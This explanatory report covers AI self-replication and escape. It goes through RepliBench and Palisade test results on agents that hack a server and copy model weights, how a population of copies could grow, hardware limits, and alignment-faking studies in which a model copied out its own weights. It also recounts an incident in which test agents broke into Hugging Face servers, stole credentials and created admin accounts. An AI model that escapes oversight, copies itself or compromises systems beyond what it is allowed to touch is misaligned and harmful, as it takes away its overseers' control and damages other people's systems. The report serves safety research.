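The weights are the one item that may be easier for the model to get. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains that a language model can't normally read its own weights, but that an agent with access to the right file system could copy the file that holds them. If the developer has encrypted that file, the agent also needs the key. The paper also explores a route in which a model writes the code and training material for a successor instead of copying itself. The models in those tests had only about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights. This route would be much harder for a frontier model, which would need a data centre to train a successor of its own size.

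The inference stack is probably a bigger obstacle for an escaping model than for a thief. A thief can keep stolen files on a disk for a year while engineers work out how to run them. An escaping model doesn't have that time, because its copy can't do any of the work until it is running. The original has to get the copy running, and the developer can shut the original down at any point. If the shutdown comes too early, only the files in someone's storage account remain, and they do nothing unless a person or another agent finds them.

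A human accomplice would remove most of these disadvantages. If someone rents the chips in their own name and fixes the software, the escaped model is in much the same position as a stolen one.

### Early work on rogue replication

METR introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in 2023. METR (2024) then described a threat it called rogue replication, in which AI agents acquire resources, copy themselves and evade shutdown. METR treats a growing population of agents as a danger in itself. Such a population needs a steady supply of new chips as well as a first server.

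AISI's RepliBench, published in 2025, tests the individual skills in four areas: obtaining resources, copying weights out, starting a model on new computers, and staying there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises RepliBench's main result: in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

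That standard is generous, because a model that succeeds in 7% of attempts would meet it if the attempts are independent. A real escape might not allow ten attempts, since each failure gives the developer another chance to notice. RepliBench also scored the skills separately, while an escaping model needs all of them in a row. A model that got through each of four stages 60% of the time would get through all four 13% of the time.

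The UK AI Security Institute reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. But it says it saw these improvements only in controlled, simplified environments.

### Copying a model from start to finish

In May 2026, Air and colleagues, from the research group Palisade, reported tests in which an agent attempted most of the sequence in a single run. Working from one prompt, the agent had to take control of another server, copy a model's weights, inference software and scaffolding to it, and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. The target server had one simple security flaw and no further defences.

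The copied model was always a small open-weight one from Alibaba's Qwen family. Agents based on Qwen models copied their own weights. Agents based on Claude and GPT copied a Qwen model with 122 billion weights because they could not copy their own, which were on Anthropic's and OpenAI's servers. The table shows how many runs reached each stage, leaving out runs in which the model refused the task.

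| Model running the agent | Runs | Took control of the server | Copied the weights | Started the software | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 |
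| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 |

GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36 runs. The earlier GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 failed in all 132 of theirs.

Nearly all the Claude models' failures came after they had taken control of the server. Claude Opus 4 usually failed to transfer the weights. Opus 4.5 transferred them in most runs and usually started the software, but the copy rarely responded. Opus 4.6 transferred the weights and got the copy to respond in 29 of 36 runs. In this simple setting, inference software was a serious obstacle to the best Claude model of November 2025 but a minor one to its successor three months later.

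The Qwen agents failed for different reasons. The 122-billion-weight model's success rate dropped most at the step where the agent that had taken control had to start a second agent to do the copying. It did so in only half of the runs that reached this step. Air and colleagues attribute most later failures to transfers that timed out or conversations that grew too long, and think better scaffolding could help.

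Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs (33%), but with so few runs its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 47%. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of its 124 runs. Its success rate is 19% if those runs are excluded and 7% if they count as failures. Refusals are weak evidence about a model trying to escape for its own reasons, though, because it would not be acting on a request.

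None of the agents had to port anything, because they installed vLLM, which already supported the Qwen models. These tests therefore give no evidence about how often an agent could manage a port.

### From one copy to many

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. With Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, 9% of attempts succeeded at the second step and 6% at the third. In a separate trial, Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented machine in Canada and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India. The spread took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first prompt. The last copy was still working when the researchers ended the trial.

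Whether such a population grows depends on a simple product:

new copies per copy = attempts before shutdown × success rate per attempt

If the result is above 1, the number of copies grows. For that to happen, each copy must make more than three attempts before someone shuts it down if the success rate is 33%, or about 17 if it is 6%. A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes in the tests, so even 17 attempts of that length would take less than a day. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 figure from the security firm Mandiant that companies took a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion.

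On those numbers, a model would have plenty of time to spread but would lack targets. The researchers had provided every machine in the trial, each with a suitable chip and a deliberate security flaw, and had pointed each copy to the next machine. On the internet, an agent would have to find servers that it could reach and break into and that had enough graphics memory. Air and colleagues think this is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test it. Success rates would surely also be lower against defended servers.

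Copying the model is also fairly conspicuous, because it involves a large file transfer, new inference software and a sudden change in chip usage. However, the companies most likely to own suitable servers are those that do AI work, and they see all of these every day.

Someone could release a self-copying agent on purpose without stealing anything, because all the Qwen models in the tests are free to download. In some runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent fetched the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first server. A closed model's weights can't be downloaded this way, so each new copy has to get all of them from an existing copy.

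### Why size matters more for an escaped model

The largest model copied in these tests took up about 119 GB. Kimi K3's files are 13 times as large, so at the download speed in the LLaMA leak they would take about two hours to transfer, compared with nine minutes for the 119 GB model.

The difference in hardware matters more. According to Air and colleagues, the two smaller models that succeeded each ran on a single Nvidia A100 chip, which costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. The model with 122 billion weights needed two H100s, at $5 to $8 an hour. The released version of Kimi K3 needs sixteen H200s, at about $69 an hour.

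A model that could earn or steal money might be able to afford that for one copy, but renting chips for a thousand copies of one of the smaller models would cost roughly $0.7 million to $1.5 million a month. A thousand copies of a model like Kimi K3 would need 16,000 H200s and cost about $50 million a month. Renting that many chips would attract attention. Each copy could run on hijacked chips instead, but far fewer organisations have sixteen linked server chips than have one. A compressed version would need perhaps half as many chips, which still rules out most targets. The need for hardware therefore limits the spread of a frontier-sized model much more than it limits a single escape.

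A frontier model might also avoid the problem by leaving a smaller model to carry on. In a sense Opus 4.6 did this in its 29 successful runs, though only because the researchers told it to. Air and colleagues mention both this kind of substitution and distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. A substitute would have only its own abilities. If it was an open-weight model, it would add little to what people can already do by downloading it, although it might be running on a server that only the frontier model could have broken into. Distillation would preserve more of the original's ability, but it takes computing power and time that an escaping model may not have.

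This workaround becomes more useful as small models improve. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded more often than Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, with less than a quarter of the weights. Both of the smaller models that succeeded are small enough, by Epoch AI's estimate, to run on a top gaming card, so the number of possible host machines may grow greatly.

### What has changed since 2024

Models have become much better at the steps that rogue replication requires. The success rate in the Palisade tests rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4 to 81% for Opus 4.6, which came out nine months later.

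Over roughly the same period, developers gave replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy originally listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. Air and colleagues report that a 2024 revision reduced it to a checkpoint and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, where it no longer delays a model's release. Models' measured ability to replicate was rising at the time, so these changes don't show that the danger is small.

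Researchers have also paid more attention to agents that stay inside the developer's systems. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses METR's 2026 study of whether models could already start rogue deployments within AI companies.

There is less evidence about whether a model would try to escape. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication by December 2025, but models have tried under more specific conditions. Greenblatt and colleagues, cited by Air and colleagues, trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then took opportunities to copy out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the comparison group. In another study, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when under operational pressure and given access to a computer cluster. These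 set-ups gave models a reason to copy themselves, so the rates can't be used to estimate how often models would do it in ordinary work.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 caused harm without having to find anything in the first table. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal research model, comparable in scale to the company's GPT-5.6 Sol, drove most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI was testing both models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems.

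Each agent used a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that carries out the actions a model chooses. The sandbox holds the agent's tools, but its weights are stored elsewhere, so an agent can escape the sandbox while its weights stay where they were.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI reports that they obtained passwords and other credentials, saw limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took private test data. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its platform.

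OpenAI does not describe the agents taking or moving model weights, and the company could stop the models by acting on its own systems. This suggests that the weights stayed on those systems.

The agents' code did run on other people's computers. A program that carries out commands is tiny and works on an ordinary server, and the model that generates the commands can run thousands of kilometres away.

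OpenAI also supplied far more computing power than an escaped model could easily have found. OpenAI says the agents mainly responsible used an extremely large amount of reasoning, and separate agents pooled their discoveries and computing power. Some test runs allowed much more reasoning than the company's products do. Agents were more likely to join in when they could work longer. An escaped copy would have had to pay for this computing power or work with less of it.

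OpenAI's ability to switch the models off was valuable, but the company used it late:

- On 27 June, staff investigated unusual activity by agents in the same test and advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after an outage that agents had caused, OpenAI took an affected system offline. The hacking tests resumed two days later.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. It did not know which model was responsible.
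- On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate. It found a link to Hugging Face the next day, and stopped the ExploitGym tests.
- By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the work it knew of that used the research model's family and had locked down the weights. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

OpenAI made the connection a week after the main intrusion, when Hugging Face had already contained it. Switching off the models prevented further harm but could not undo what they had done. OpenAI also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and rebuild a group of its own servers. Shutting down one model doesn't remove the access it has opened for others. On 19 July, agents based on another internal model had regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind.

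None of these measures would have stopped a copy on another company's server. It would also have run without the instructions and scaffolding that OpenAI uses in its products. In a test built after the incident, OpenAI found that those instructions and scaffolding could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems it was not supposed to touch.

It is hard to say how close the incident came to a real escape. On 19 July agents gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research servers, but OpenAI does not say whether they could have reached any model's weights from there. If they had copied the weights out, they would still have needed somewhere to run the model. The Hugging Face servers where they ran commands were for processing datasets, which doesn't normally require large numbers of linked AI chips. But the agents had also obtained credentials for Hugging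 Face's cloud accounts, and cloud accounts can sometimes be used to rent such chips. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether that would have been enough, because the model's size and inference stack are unknown.
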